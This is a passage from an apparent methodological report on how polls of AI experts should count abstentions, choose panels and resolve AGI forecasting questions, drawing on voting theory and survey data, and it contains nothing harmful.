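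Felsenthal and Machover (2002), in *Models and reality*, complained that nearly all mathematical models of voting power similarly left out abstention as a separate choice. As a result, theorists had wrongly described real institutions, including the UN Security Council, as if their members could only vote yes or no.

A third possible default is to ask again. Another Manifold question, *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?*, stays open until more than 50 percent of the respondents in an annual poll say that AGI existed in the previous year. The denominator is clear, but only a "yes" majority can end the series. Suppose most people in the field think there is no AGI, and each year's poll has a 10 percent chance of producing a "yes" majority by accident. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one accidental majority within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about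 65 percent. A repeated poll is fairer if a majority for either answer can end it and the rules limit the number of attempts.

### What the missing experts might have said

In the ten-person poll, six experts took no position. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, show how to calculate what such a poll reveals if the pollster assumes nothing about the missing answers. Let *r* be the share of invited people who take a position, and *s* the share of "yes" among them. At one extreme, everyone missing would have said no, and at the other, everyone missing would have said yes. True support therefore lies between

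*s* × *r* and *s* × *r* + (1 − *r*).

In the ten-person poll, *s* is 0.75 and *r* is 0.4, so the lower limit is 0.30 and the upper limit is 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90. Between three and nine of the ten experts may favour "yes". The width of the range, 60 percentage points, is the share of missing answers. Inviting more people does not narrow the range if the proportions stay the same, so a poll of 1,000 experts would also leave support anywhere between 30 and 90 percent.

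If nothing is known about the missing answers, Dominitz and Manski recommend the middle of the range as the best single estimate, because it minimizes the worst-case error. Here the middle is 60 percent, which can be off by at most 30 points. The usual estimate, 75 percent, can be off by 45 points, since the true figure may be 30 percent.

Dominitz and Manski use the example of an election poll that the *New York Times* and Siena College conducted in the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4 percent. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4 percent preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. That margin covers only random sampling error. When Dominitz and Manski allowed for every possible opinion among nonrespondents, the result became 50.1 percent, plus or minus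 49.3 points. They define their margin somewhat differently, but that explains very little of the increase.

A range that wide is useless for predicting an election, but pollsters can narrow it because they usually have some idea of what non-responders think. If between 30 and 70 percent of them preferred Trump, the range shrinks from 49.3 to 19.7 points. An organiser can narrow the range for the ten experts in the same way. If between two and four of the missing six would have said yes, total support is between 50 and 70 percent. If the share of "yes" among the six is within ten points of the 75 percent among the other four, four or five of the six would have said yes, and total support is 70 or 80 percent. The organiser needs a reason for each assumption, such as evidence that the silent experts were on holiday rather than avoiding the subject.

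Official statistics often depend on a stronger assumption. In *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, Manski (2016) writes that the standard practice is to assume that non-response is random among people with the same known characteristics. Agencies then publish a single number where he would give a range.

The range also assumes that all six missing experts have an opinion they could have given. This is plausible for someone who was too busy to reply, but less so for someone who answered "I don't know" because she had no opinion. If the organiser accepts that the three experts who answered "I don't know" have no opinion, only the three silent experts' views remain unknown. The final count could then be anything from six to one for "yes" to four to three for "no", so their answers could still reverse the verdict.

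Each counting rule is in effect a guess about the missing experts.

| Rule | How "I don't know" counts | How silence counts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of substantive answers | As if these experts would divide like the four who took a position | The same |
| Majority of all replies | Against "yes" | As if these experts would divide like the seven who replied |
| Majority of all invited | Against "yes" | Against "yes" |
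| Plurality | In favour of a third answer | As if these experts would divide like the seven who replied |

The guess behind a majority of substantive answers doesn't have to be exactly right. "Yes" would have a majority among all ten experts if three of the six who took no position favoured it, a smaller proportion than the three out of four among those who did take one.

The most cautious rule requires a majority of all invited experts. "Yes" has such a majority exactly when the lower limit of Dominitz and Manski's range is above 50 percent, so the missing experts could not overturn the result whatever they thought. This rule requires a very high response rate. If 75 percent of the substantive answers are "yes", more than two-thirds of the invited experts must take a position for "yes" to win.

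### When silence is stronger than "no"

Many parliaments have a *quorum*, the minimum attendance for a vote to be valid. A poll organiser might similarly require a minimum number of replies, so that three or four people can't decide for the whole field. But this gives some experts a reason not to answer.

Suppose the ten-person poll needs at least eight replies to be valid, and a majority of substantive answers then decides the result. Farah, one of the three experts who have not replied, thinks the answer is no. If she replies "no", the poll has its eight replies and "yes" wins by three to two. If she stays silent, it has only seven and "yes" can't win. Her honest answer would therefore help the side she disagrees with.

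Laruelle and Valenciano trace the problem to a conflict between the rule's majority and quorum requirements. An opponent who votes "no" makes a majority harder to reach but also helps meet the quorum, and which effect is greater depends on how many other people take part. They found this combination of requirements in several parliaments, including the UK House of Commons, where the quorum is 40 of 650 members.

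A minimum number of *substantive* answers creates the same incentive for people who do reply. Suppose the poll requires five, and Goran, who answered "I don't know", actually leans towards "no". If he answers "no", there are five substantive answers and "yes" wins by three to two. By answering "I don't know", he leaves the poll one answer short of the minimum.

Until 1890, the US House of Representatives had a rule of this kind, which determined the quorum by the number of votes cast. Members of the minority could block a decision by sitting in the chamber and refusing to vote, a tactic known as the "disappearing quorum". Speaker Thomas Reed ended it by counting everyone present. Opponents then had to leave the building to get the same effect. Members of the Texas House did this in 2003, when 51 of its 150 members walked out and left it one short of its quorum of 100.

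The remedy is to require a minimum number of votes for the winning side instead of a minimum total. Laruelle and Valenciano cite German and Hungarian referendums in which a proposal needed more votes for it than against it and support from a quarter of all eligible voters. A "no" vote can't help the proposal reach that quarter. In a poll, the same minimum can apply to "yes" and "no", so that neither side gains by staying silent.

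### Decisions and facts

Most of the literature on abstention is about decisions, such as whether to pass a law. Only some of its arguments apply to a classification poll, which is meant to establish a fact, or at least an informed judgement about one.

Vermeule (2007) argues in *Absolute Majority Rules* that requiring a majority of all eligible voters is often better than requiring a majority of those present and voting. One of his main reasons is that it protects a majority from a well-organised minority. In a parliament of 100 with 51 members present, a proposal can pass by 26 votes to 25 even if it would have lost by 74 to 26 in a full house. Requiring 51 votes prevents this.

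Polls have the same weakness, since people with strong views may be more willing to answer. If every invited critic of deep learning replied and most of the others didn't, a majority of substantive answers could misrepresent the group. But counting every missing answer as a "no" could misrepresent it too. When a bill in parliament fails to get 51 votes, the existing law stays in place, which is usually a sensible default, but a new AI system has no existing classification to return to.

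In *The Properties of Simple Vs. Absolute Majority Rule*, Dougherty and Edward (2010) reach a different conclusion from Vermeule's. They calculated how a majority of those voting and a majority of all members perform on five criteria. When members vote sincerely, a majority of those voting does better on four of the five under most conditions. When members vote strategically, the two rules perform much more similarly. This only indirectly supports counting substantive answers in a poll, because criteria of this kind measure how well a decision serves the people who vote, and whether a system rests on deep learning does not depend on what the experts want.

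The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, offers an argument that fits factual questions much better. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority. Vermeule mentions it as a reason to want more legislators to vote. But the theorem is not a reason to include people who have no idea. Suppose three informed experts each have an 80 percent chance of being right. Their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If two people who guess at random join them, the majority of five is right only about 82 percent of the time. This supports leaving "I don't know" answers out of the count, provided they come from people who really are uninformed.

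Vermeule also sees some merit in ambiguous abstention. When a bill needs a majority of all members, a legislator can help defeat it by staying away, without openly opposing it. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham condemned such absences as an evasion of duty, but Vermeule replies that they can protect legislators from powerful interest groups. An expert may need similar protection if she depends on the company that built the system. A secret ballot would protect her without counting every absence as a vote against "yes".

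Some American states treat abstainers and absentees differently in referendums. In Illinois, a constitutional amendment can pass with the support of a majority of everyone who votes in the election. Under this rule, a citizen who votes for governor but leaves the amendment blank counts against it, while one who stays at home does not. Vermeule tentatively suggests that a blank vote may be a sign of uncertainty and absence a sign of indifference. The distinction is also useful in polls, since "I don't know" may mean that an informed expert finds the case difficult, while silence may mean only that the expert was too busy to reply. The published results should report both, but counting uncertainty about whether a system rests on deep learning as a "no" is no more justified than counting it as a "yes".

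### The case for each rule

A majority of substantive answers is the best basic rule for a classification poll. It shows which side the experts with an opinion favour, gives the same result when the question is reversed, and works even when many people don't reply. Its main fault is that very few people may decide the result, and they may be the careless ones.

Requiring a majority of all replies suits a claim that should have positive support before anyone repeats it. If a company wants to advertise that "most experts who replied" consider its system a new kind of AI, "I don't know" answers should count against the advertisement. Failing to reach a majority does not show that the opposite claim is true.

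Requiring a majority of everyone invited makes sense for a small panel whose members have agreed in advance to answer, perhaps for a fee. It can't work in an open survey of researchers. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, so even a unanimous answer would have fallen far short of a majority of those invited.

Plurality is useful when the ballot has three or more real answers, such as "mainly deep learning", "mainly symbolic methods" and "an even mixture". The winner may then have well under half of the votes. If four experts choose deep learning, three choose symbolic methods and three choose a mixture, deep learning wins under plurality, although six of the ten chose something else.

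For a forecasting question like Barnett's, a reasonable compromise is a majority of substantive answers with a minimum number of votes for the winning side. With ten experts, the resolution criteria could read as follows:

1. The organiser publishes the names of ten experts before sending out the ballot, and does not add or replace anyone afterwards.
2. The ballot asks "Does this system rest mainly on deep learning?", defines "mainly" and "deep learning", and offers the answers "yes", "no" and "I don't know".
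3. The experts have four weeks to reply. If someone replies more than once, only her last reply before the deadline counts. Silence, "I don't know", and blank, unclear or late replies count for neither side.
4. The question resolves as yes if more experts answer "yes" than "no" and at least four answer "yes". It resolves as no if more experts answer "no" than "yes" and at least four answer "no".
5. In every other case, including a tie, the organiser repeats the poll once, six months later, with the same experts and the same rules. If the second poll does not meet either condition in point 4, the question is void.
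6. The question is also void if the organiser has not completed the necessary polls within a year of the system's release.

The minimum of four is adjustable. With a minimum of one, a plain majority of substantive answers would decide the question, while a minimum of six would require a majority of all ten experts for either "yes" or "no". In the example, "yes" leads by three to one but is one vote short, so the organiser must repeat the poll. If one of the experts who answered "I don't know" has learned more by then and says yes, the question resolves as yes by four to one. If she says no, "yes" still leads by three to two, but the question is void because neither answer has four votes.

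## Who is asked, and how far a small panel can mislead

If an organiser publishes the names of ten experts before the vote, nobody can later replace an expert who gives an unwelcome answer. But ten other experts might have reached a different verdict under the same rules, by chance or because the organiser recruited them from somewhere else.

### What chance does to a random panel

Suppose that 60 percent of all AI researchers would say that a new system rests mainly on deep learning, and the other 40 percent would say that it does not. An organiser draws a panel of *n* researchers at random. If *p* is the share of the field that would say yes, the probability of exactly *k* "yes" votes is

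C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. The probability of a "yes" majority is the sum of these terms for every *k* above *n*/2. A panel of five needs three, four or five "yes" votes, so its probability is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68.

So the majority of a panel of five randomly chosen experts would disagree with the majority of their field nearly a third of the time. The table shows the probability of a "yes" majority for other panels and levels of support.

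| Share of the field that would say yes | 3 experts | 5 experts | 9 experts | 25 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% | 85% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% | 98% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A small panel is good enough when the field largely agrees. When the field is split 60 to 40, a panel of nine experts is not much more likely than a panel of three to match the field's majority, and the organiser would need about 65 experts for a 95 percent chance of doing so.

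The winning margin, counted in votes, determines how strongly a verdict indicates which way the field leans. A vote of three to two for "yes" is 1.5 times as likely in a field with 60 percent support as in one with 40 percent. The same is true of a vote of 13 to 12, because each "yes" multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.4 and each "no" divides it by the same amount. A one-vote win in a panel of 25 is therefore no better evidence than a one-vote win in a panel of five. A unanimous "yes" from a panel of five is about 7.6 times as likely in the first field as in the second. The organiser should publish the number of votes on each side as well as the verdict.

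"I don't know" answers make small panels even less reliable. Suppose each of the five experts has a 0.4 probability of giving that answer, whatever they would otherwise have said, and "yes" requires a majority of all five. Each expert then says "yes" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the probability of a "yes" majority falls from 0.68 to 0.25. If the organiser treats a failed majority as "no", about three in four such panels will produce a "no" result even though the field favours "yes" by three to two. If only "yes" and "no" answers count towards the majority, "yes" wins in 53 percent of cases, "no" wins in 26 percent, and the other 21 percent are ties.

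### The Condorcet jury theorem and shared mistakes

A panel that reflects its field perfectly will still be wrong if the field is wrong. By the Condorcet jury theorem, the majority of a larger group is more often right if members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. The formula above gives the size of this effect if *p* now stands for the probability that one expert answers correctly. With *p* at 0.6, the majority is right 68 percent of the time on a panel of five and about 98 percent of the time on a panel of 101.

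The theorem also implies that adding experts helps only if each is right more than half the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of a panel of five is right 32 percent of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 only about 2 percent.

That assumption is fair for a classification poll in which the experts have good information and a clear definition. Without a definition of "mainly", there may be no correct answer. The assumption is less safe in an advance poll. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that specialists in other subjects have often predicted poorly.

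AI researchers have a mixed record at forecasting AI progress. In autumn 2019, researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues gave a 50 percent chance that an AI system would outperform professional testers on all Atari games by 2024. In March 2020, DeepMind published a system that met this milestone. But researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected about four of the milestones in their survey to be reached by the start of 2022, and only two were. These are too few events to show whether researchers are generally too cautious or too hopeful.

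Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose all the experts on a panel rely on the same inspection report about a new system, and the report has an 80 percent chance of being accurate. Each expert classifies the system correctly with probability 0.8 if the report is accurate and 0.3 if it is misleading. Each expert is then right 70 percent of the time overall (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), but the experts tend to be wrong at the same time.

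| Panel size | Majority is right: independent experts | Majority is right: same report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

The panel can hardly do better than the report, however many experts join. Adding experts cancels out individual errors of judgement, but they all rely on the same faulty information. Separate reports would help more. If three panels of nine each received a different report of this quality, with unrelated errors, the majority of the three verdicts would be right 90 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for the same 27 experts sharing one report.

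Shared training can have the same effect as a shared report. Researchers who learned from the same textbooks and published at the same conferences may all regard a certain component as an ordinary part of a neural network, or all overlook it. No survey has measured how strongly such errors correlate among AI researchers, but some results suggest common influences. In the three AI Impacts surveys, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task earlier than those who took theirs in North America. In the 2023 survey, the Asian-educated group's date was 11 years earlier than that of everyone else combined.

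The form of a question can also push a whole group's answers in one direction. Grace and colleagues got very different dates from the fixed-probability and fixed-period forms of their question about all tasks. At least one of these dates must be far wrong, although each is based on answers from more than 800 people. A slanted briefing or ballot could similarly bias a poll on deep learning, and a larger panel wouldn't correct the bias.

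### An AGI conference in Müller and Bostrom's sample

The organiser of a poll chooses which experts to invite, and those invited choose whether to answer, so the respondents are not the random sample of the field that this report has assumed so far. Müller and Bostrom invited four groups to their 2012 and 2013 survey, which included the checklist of research approaches, and the groups responded at very different rates. The last column of the table shows the year by which the median respondent saw a 50 percent chance of human-level AI.

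| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

Participants in the AGI conferences received 20 percent of the invitations but gave 42 percent of the answers. Müller and Bostrom had organised one of these conferences and hosted the other, so the participants knew who was asking. People who belonged to more than one group filled in the questionnaire once, but their answers counted in each group, so the 170 responses came from fewer than 170 people.

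Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, criticised this sample. Only 29 of the 170 were leading AI experts by citations. The largest group, which was also the most willing to answer, came from a specialised area whose researchers try to build general intelligence directly. He argued that these researchers might be predisposed to expect it early.

In January and February 2017, Walsh conducted a larger survey with the same definition. He surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and, for comparison, 548 readers of a news website who had followed a link in an article about an AI program that beat top poker players. The median 50 percent date was 2061 for the AI experts, 2065 for the robotics experts and 2039 for the readers. The date for Müller and Bostrom's respondents was 2040, closer to that of the readers than to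 those of Walsh's experts.

The AGI conferences cannot explain the whole difference. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave 2050, still 11 years earlier than Walsh's AI experts did. Part of the remaining gap may come from the form of the answers. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year, while Walsh offered a list with nothing between 2050 and 2075 and estimated his medians by interpolating between the listed dates. His respondents had also just judged which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation, which may have made them think of obstacles. Walsh did not avoid self-selection either. He sent his questionnaire to robotics experts until at least 100 had replied, and he gives no response rate for either expert group.

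Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, tried to test the same suspicion in 2016 by polling 193 fellows of AAAI, the scientific society. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5 percent expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away and 25 percent said it would never arrive. Walsh found it hard to compare these results with Müller and Bostrom's, because Etzioni had asked about a more advanced kind of AI and offered only four answers.

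For a poll on deep learning, the checklist is a more relevant example of how the choice of respondents can affect results. Among the AGI conference participants, 46 percent ticked whole brain emulation as one of the approaches that might contribute most, but none of the most-cited authors did. The overall figure was 29 percent. If the two groups had swapped sizes, with 29 people from the AGI conferences and 72 from the most-cited list, it would have been about 17 percent without anyone changing their mind.

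Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups on any other approach, including artificial neural networks. This is mildly reassuring for a poll on deep learning, but groups of 26 to 72 people are so small that only a large difference would show up.

Müller and Bostrom also worried that people who reject the idea of human-level AI would not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the conference on the philosophy of AI, refused because he considered the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To find out what other non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email to answer, and three did. The two from the most-cited list expected human-level AI earlier than others in their group, and the third, from the other group, gave a date between that group's median and mean.

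Müller and Bostrom therefore found no support for the worry that the experts who hadn't replied expected later dates, but they warned that the sample was too small for a confident judgement. The other 25 still didn't answer, and they probably included the people with the strongest objections to the survey.

### Who answered among 2,778 researchers

Grace and colleagues examined participation much more thoroughly. They sent their 2023 survey to 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses (15 percent). They had first tried the survey on two small groups and offered $50 to only one. Many more people in that group answered, so they offered the payment to everyone. Their invitation described the topic only vaguely, as the future of AI progress, to make it harder for people to choose whether to take part based on their opinions.

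They then used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61 percent as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to answer as the average invited researcher, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely.

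Such imbalances distort a result only if the missing groups think differently. Most of the characteristics had no statistically significant link to respondents' beliefs about when machines that can do every task will arrive or what effects they will have. The exceptions were women, who expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, and people educated in Asia, who expected earlier dates. Only 7.6 percent of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when such machines would arrive, so the survey had not mainly attracted enthusiasts. Grace and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of strong participation bias.

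Suppose industry researchers make up 28 percent of the field but only 18 percent of respondents to a poll on deep learning, which is about what the figure of 61 percent would produce, and that 90 percent of them would answer "yes", compared with 50 percent of everyone else. True support is then 61 percent, but the poll result is 57 percent. Even with a 40-point gap between the groups, the error is only four points, and the organiser could correct it by giving each industry answer more weight.

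Weighting can't correct for opinions that the organiser doesn't observe. If critics of deep learning are more willing to reply than supporters of the same age, employer and country, the sample will match the field on every measured characteristic and still give too many "no" answers. The comparison by Grace and colleagues can't rule this out, because public records don't show what the researchers who didn't reply think.

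Their survey also shows how strongly opinion can vary with interest in a subject. Among respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, 71 percent gave more than a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little or very little about them. More thought may have improved the first group's judgement, or they may have thought about the subject because they were already worried. An organiser who appoints only researchers known for writing about whether deep learning leads to AGI faces the same uncertainty, since these researchers may know the dispute best or may have taken sides before they started writing about it.

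### What 49 people could not show

An organiser may also want to know whether experts have changed their minds, such as between an advance poll and a classification poll. Asking the same people twice seems ideal, because a new sample can't then explain any difference. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey. They received 84 replies and could match and analyse the answers of 49 people. In 2016 this group had given a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2062, and in 2019 the date was 2076.

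The 14-year shift was not statistically significant. If opinion had not changed, a difference of this size could easily have appeared among 49 people whose dates vary so widely. Zhang and colleagues also tested the two forms of the question separately. If there had been no real change, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed was 3 percent for the fixed periods and 86 percent for the fixed probabilities. The first figure would normally count as significant, but with two independent tests there is about a 6 percent chance that at least one will reach 3 percent by luck.

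The people whom Zhang and colleagues contacted for the first time gave a 50 percent date of 2060, only two years later than the 2016 survey's date calculated the same way, though the definition of human-level AI had changed slightly. Researchers' forecasts may have moved later by 14 years, by two, or not at all. The "not significant" result means that 49 people were too few to tell whether opinion had changed, and it isn't evidence that opinion stayed the same.

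A panel of five or nine can show far less. Suppose five experts classify a system, read a new inspection report and vote again, and all five switch from "yes" to "no". If each switch were equally likely to go either way, the chance that all five would go the same way is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6 percent. This is above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, so a panel of five can't reach significance even if everyone switches. A panel of nine can reach it only if at least six people switch in one direction and none in the other, or if eight switch in one direction and one in the other. If ten people switch in a panel of 49, at least nine must go the same way.

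The second vote may still be more accurate, because the experts know more, but the organiser could not use it to claim that opinion in the field has shifted.

### Who is an expert on what a system rests on

Someone can know a lot about AI without being able to judge what a particular system is built from. Müller and Bostrom's respondents rated their own expertise in technical AI work at an average of 6.26 on a scale from 0 to 9. Twenty gave philosophy as their main discipline and 14 gave psychology or cognitive science. Many of these people could not read a system's design and say what each part does, though they may have useful views on when human-level AI will arrive.

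Technical researchers have gaps in their knowledge too. In Field's survey, 44 percent of the academics had never heard of Markov random fields or had only heard the name. These statistical models represent which quantities depend directly on each other, and they do not need neural networks. If an AGI contained one, many AI academics would have to look it up before they could say whether it was a minor part.

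Deep-learning researchers are the obvious people to ask, since they can best judge what a network contributes. They might lean towards "yes" because an AGI built on deep learning would be a triumph for their field, or towards "no" because someone who works on networks every day may see a new memory module as a radical departure when an outsider would see it as one more layer. There is little evidence for either tendency. Grace and colleagues compared people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two machine-learning conferences, with those who had published only at the other venues in their survey. The two groups' predictions of when machines will be able to do every task differed by about three months. But some of the other venues were also machine-learning ones, and people who agree on a date can disagree about the method.

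Researchers in rival approaches, such as symbolic AI, are more likely to recognise a component that is not deep learning and to understand its role. But loyalty to their own approach could lead them to answer "no". One of Field's respondents wrote that neural techniques could never produce AGI. The evidence that researchers in rival approaches would answer differently is still indirect, because the surveys did not group respondents by the methods they work on.

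Field divides respondents by type of job, but the differences between the groups are not very informative. Academics and industry respondents hardly differed on whether existing methods can produce AGI. The seven or so AI safety researchers agreed more, but most of them came from one fellowship in Cambridge. People from the same programme may share teachers, reading and friends, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

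The system's builders know the most about it but have an interest in the verdict. The organiser can use their knowledge without giving them a vote by having them answer the panel's factual questions in writing and letting the panel interpret the answers.

How the organiser divides the seats between deep-learning researchers and researchers in rival approaches can matter more than the size of the panel. For example, a deep-learning researcher might say "yes" with probability 0.8, and a researcher in a rival approach with probability 0.3.

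| Panel of five | Probability of a "yes" majority |
|---|---|
| 4 deep-learning researchers, 1 rival | 87% |
| 3 deep-learning researchers, 2 rivals | 72% |
| 2 deep-learning researchers, 3 rivals | 49% |
| 1 deep-learning researcher, 4 rivals | 30% |

Moving two seats from one group to the other can turn a probable "yes" into an even chance. An organiser can avoid hand-picking panel members by drawing them at random from a public list, such as authors at named conferences, but must still decide how many to draw from each group. If nine out of ten researchers work on deep learning, a proportional panel of ten has one member from a rival approach. If each side gets five seats instead, a rival researcher is nine times as likely to be drawn as a deep-learning researcher.

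A proportional panel is better if the organiser wants to know what the field thinks. Equal seats are better if the purpose is to have both sides examine the system, because a single rival could easily miss something or be outvoted without being heard. Either way, the organiser should publish the votes by group, because a five-to-five result could mean that both groups are divided, or that all the deep-learning researchers said "yes" and all their rivals said "no".

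## What goes wrong when a poll settles a forecast

If a poll of experts settles a forecasting question, forecasters score well by predicting how the experts will vote, even if the experts are wrong. Someone who is certain that the first AGI will rest on deep learning still has to allow for a panel that votes "no", and someone who is certain that it won't has to allow for a mistaken "yes". The best forecast is

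probability of "yes" = (probability the claim is true × chance of a "yes" verdict if it is true) + (probability the claim is false × chance of a "yes" verdict if it is false).

Take a forecaster who gives a 97 percent chance to deep learning being the main part of the first AGI. She thinks that the panel will vote "yes" with probability 0.9 if this is true and 0.2 if it is false. Her forecast should be

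0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.873 + 0.006 ≈ 0.88.

The nine-point drop comes from the chance that the panel fails to recognise a deep-learning system. Mistaken "yes" verdicts matter more when the claim is unlikely. If a forecaster gave the claim only a 3 percent chance, the same panel would raise her forecast to 22 percent.

However sure she is, her forecast has to stay between 20 and 90 percent, the chances of a "yes" verdict when the claim is certainly false and certainly true. Nobody who trusted a panel this little could enter 95 percent, the Metaculus median on Barnett's question. To find the belief behind a forecast, let *t* be the chance of a "yes" verdict if the claim is true and *f* the chance if it is false:

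belief = (forecast − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

| *t* | *f* | Belief behind a forecast of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 100% | 50% | 90% |
| 96% | 20% | 99% |
| 90% | 20% | None |

The second row is quite realistic. New AI systems are usually labelled deep learning, so a panel might well apply that label to a hybrid that relies mainly on another method. Nobody knows who will classify the first AGI for Barnett's question, so the 95 percent forecast could reflect somewhat lower or higher confidence in deep learning itself.

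### Predicting other forecasters

In July 2020, Metaculus opened *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first...*, a question that top forecasters' opinions would settle. Participants predicted the date that those forecasters would give for the arrival of AGI. The median prediction of the 81 participants was May 2035, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance to dates between May 2031 and October 2040. The result was June 2030, almost five years before the median and outside that range.

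This result doesn't show when AGI will arrive. If it arrives in 2035, a participant who entered 2035 was right about AGI but still scored worse than someone who guessed that the top forecasters would become more optimistic. A copy of the question's page doesn't show who the top forecasters were or how many answered, so June 2030 could be the view of a handful of people or of a large group.

Such a question lets forecasters get a score after two years instead of waiting for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute used a related method, *reciprocal scoring*, for the long-run questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which Rose Hadshar and the institute describe in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. Under this method, forecasters earn more the closer they come to the forecasts of another skilled group. This rewards careful thought if the other group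 also thinks carefully, but it also rewards forecasters for sharing the other group's blind spots.

### Nick Bostrom as the only judge

The XPT's 169 forecasters were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments. One question was when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. The table gives the median probabilities as of 31 October 2022.

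| Group | Number who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

If Bostrom is the only judge, there can be no dispute about who votes or what counts as a majority. But the answer then depends on his standard for AGI, which he may change, and on his being available to give it. He was born in 1973 and would turn 127 in 2100, so the last column depends on whoever judges in his place.

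After the tournament, the institute asked participants directly about AGI, which it defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would. The superforecasters' median was 13 percent by 2070. They had earlier given a 20.5 percent chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, even though the later question allowed twenty more years. The experts gave 25 percent for AGI by 2070, compared with 45.5 percent for Bostrom affirming it by 2050.

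Part of the gap may come from who answered, because 78 superforecasters and 59 experts took the later survey, far more than had answered the Bostrom question. The later survey also had no rewards for accuracy and no team discussion. But a lenient judge could produce a gap this large on his own. A forecaster might think that strict AGI has a 13 percent chance of existing, and that Bostrom is 95 percent likely to affirm it if it does and 10 percent likely to apply the word to something weaker if it doesn't. Her forecast would then be 0.13 × 0.95 + 0.87 × 0.10, or about 21 percent.

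### A panel that votes on its own predictions

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has to settle some of the questions it forecasts. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts surveyed in August and September 2025 predicted what percentage of LEAP's expert panellists will agree, by the end of 2030, that each of seven limitations of AI is "a serious cognitive limitation" of the best systems.

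| Limitation | Median prediction | Middle half of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Judging its own knowledge and continuing to learn | 55% | 30–70% |
| Acting in the physical world | 50% | 30–75% |
| Generalising to new situations | 50% | 25–60% |
| Making things up | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Working with other AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

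The panel also supplied the list of limitations. A team member explained in a comment under the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), that panellists first named limitations in their own words and the team then turned the most common ones into a forecasting question.

Some experts' explanations were about how their colleagues would vote. One expected better tools to reduce made-up answers until "only a minority will still call them serious". Another thought that failures on unfamiliar tasks would still look like a serious barrier, "especially by economists and policymakers". Others wrote only about what AI will be able to do. The medians therefore mix predictions about AI with predictions about colleagues. Who those colleagues are matters a great deal, because 157 of the 277 experts were economists or think-tank staff and only 63 were computer scientists.

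A panellist could vote to make her own prediction come true. The temptation is slight in a panel of 277, where one vote moves the result by about a third of a percentage point, but greater in a panel of five, where it moves the result by 20 points. However large the panel is, people who said in 2025 that a limitation was fundamental may also be reluctant to say in 2030 that it has gone. The organisers could reduce both problems by having one half of the panel judge the questions that the other half forecast.

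Financial stakes are also a smaller problem in LEAP than they would be in a panel of five. *Introducing LEAP* reports that 20 of the 76 industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Those 20 are about 6 percent of the full panel of 339, so they could reverse only a close result even if they all voted in their employers' interest.

People can easily confuse a share of votes with a probability, as happened with another LEAP question. Panellists expected the rapid-progress scenario to get 23 percent of votes in 2030, but Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23 percent *chance* of rapid progress. A reader objected under the announcement that panellists had predicted vote shares, and that nobody could work out their probabilities from those. The institute then corrected the wording.

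The table shows three imaginary panellists who all give 23 percent as the average share they expect.

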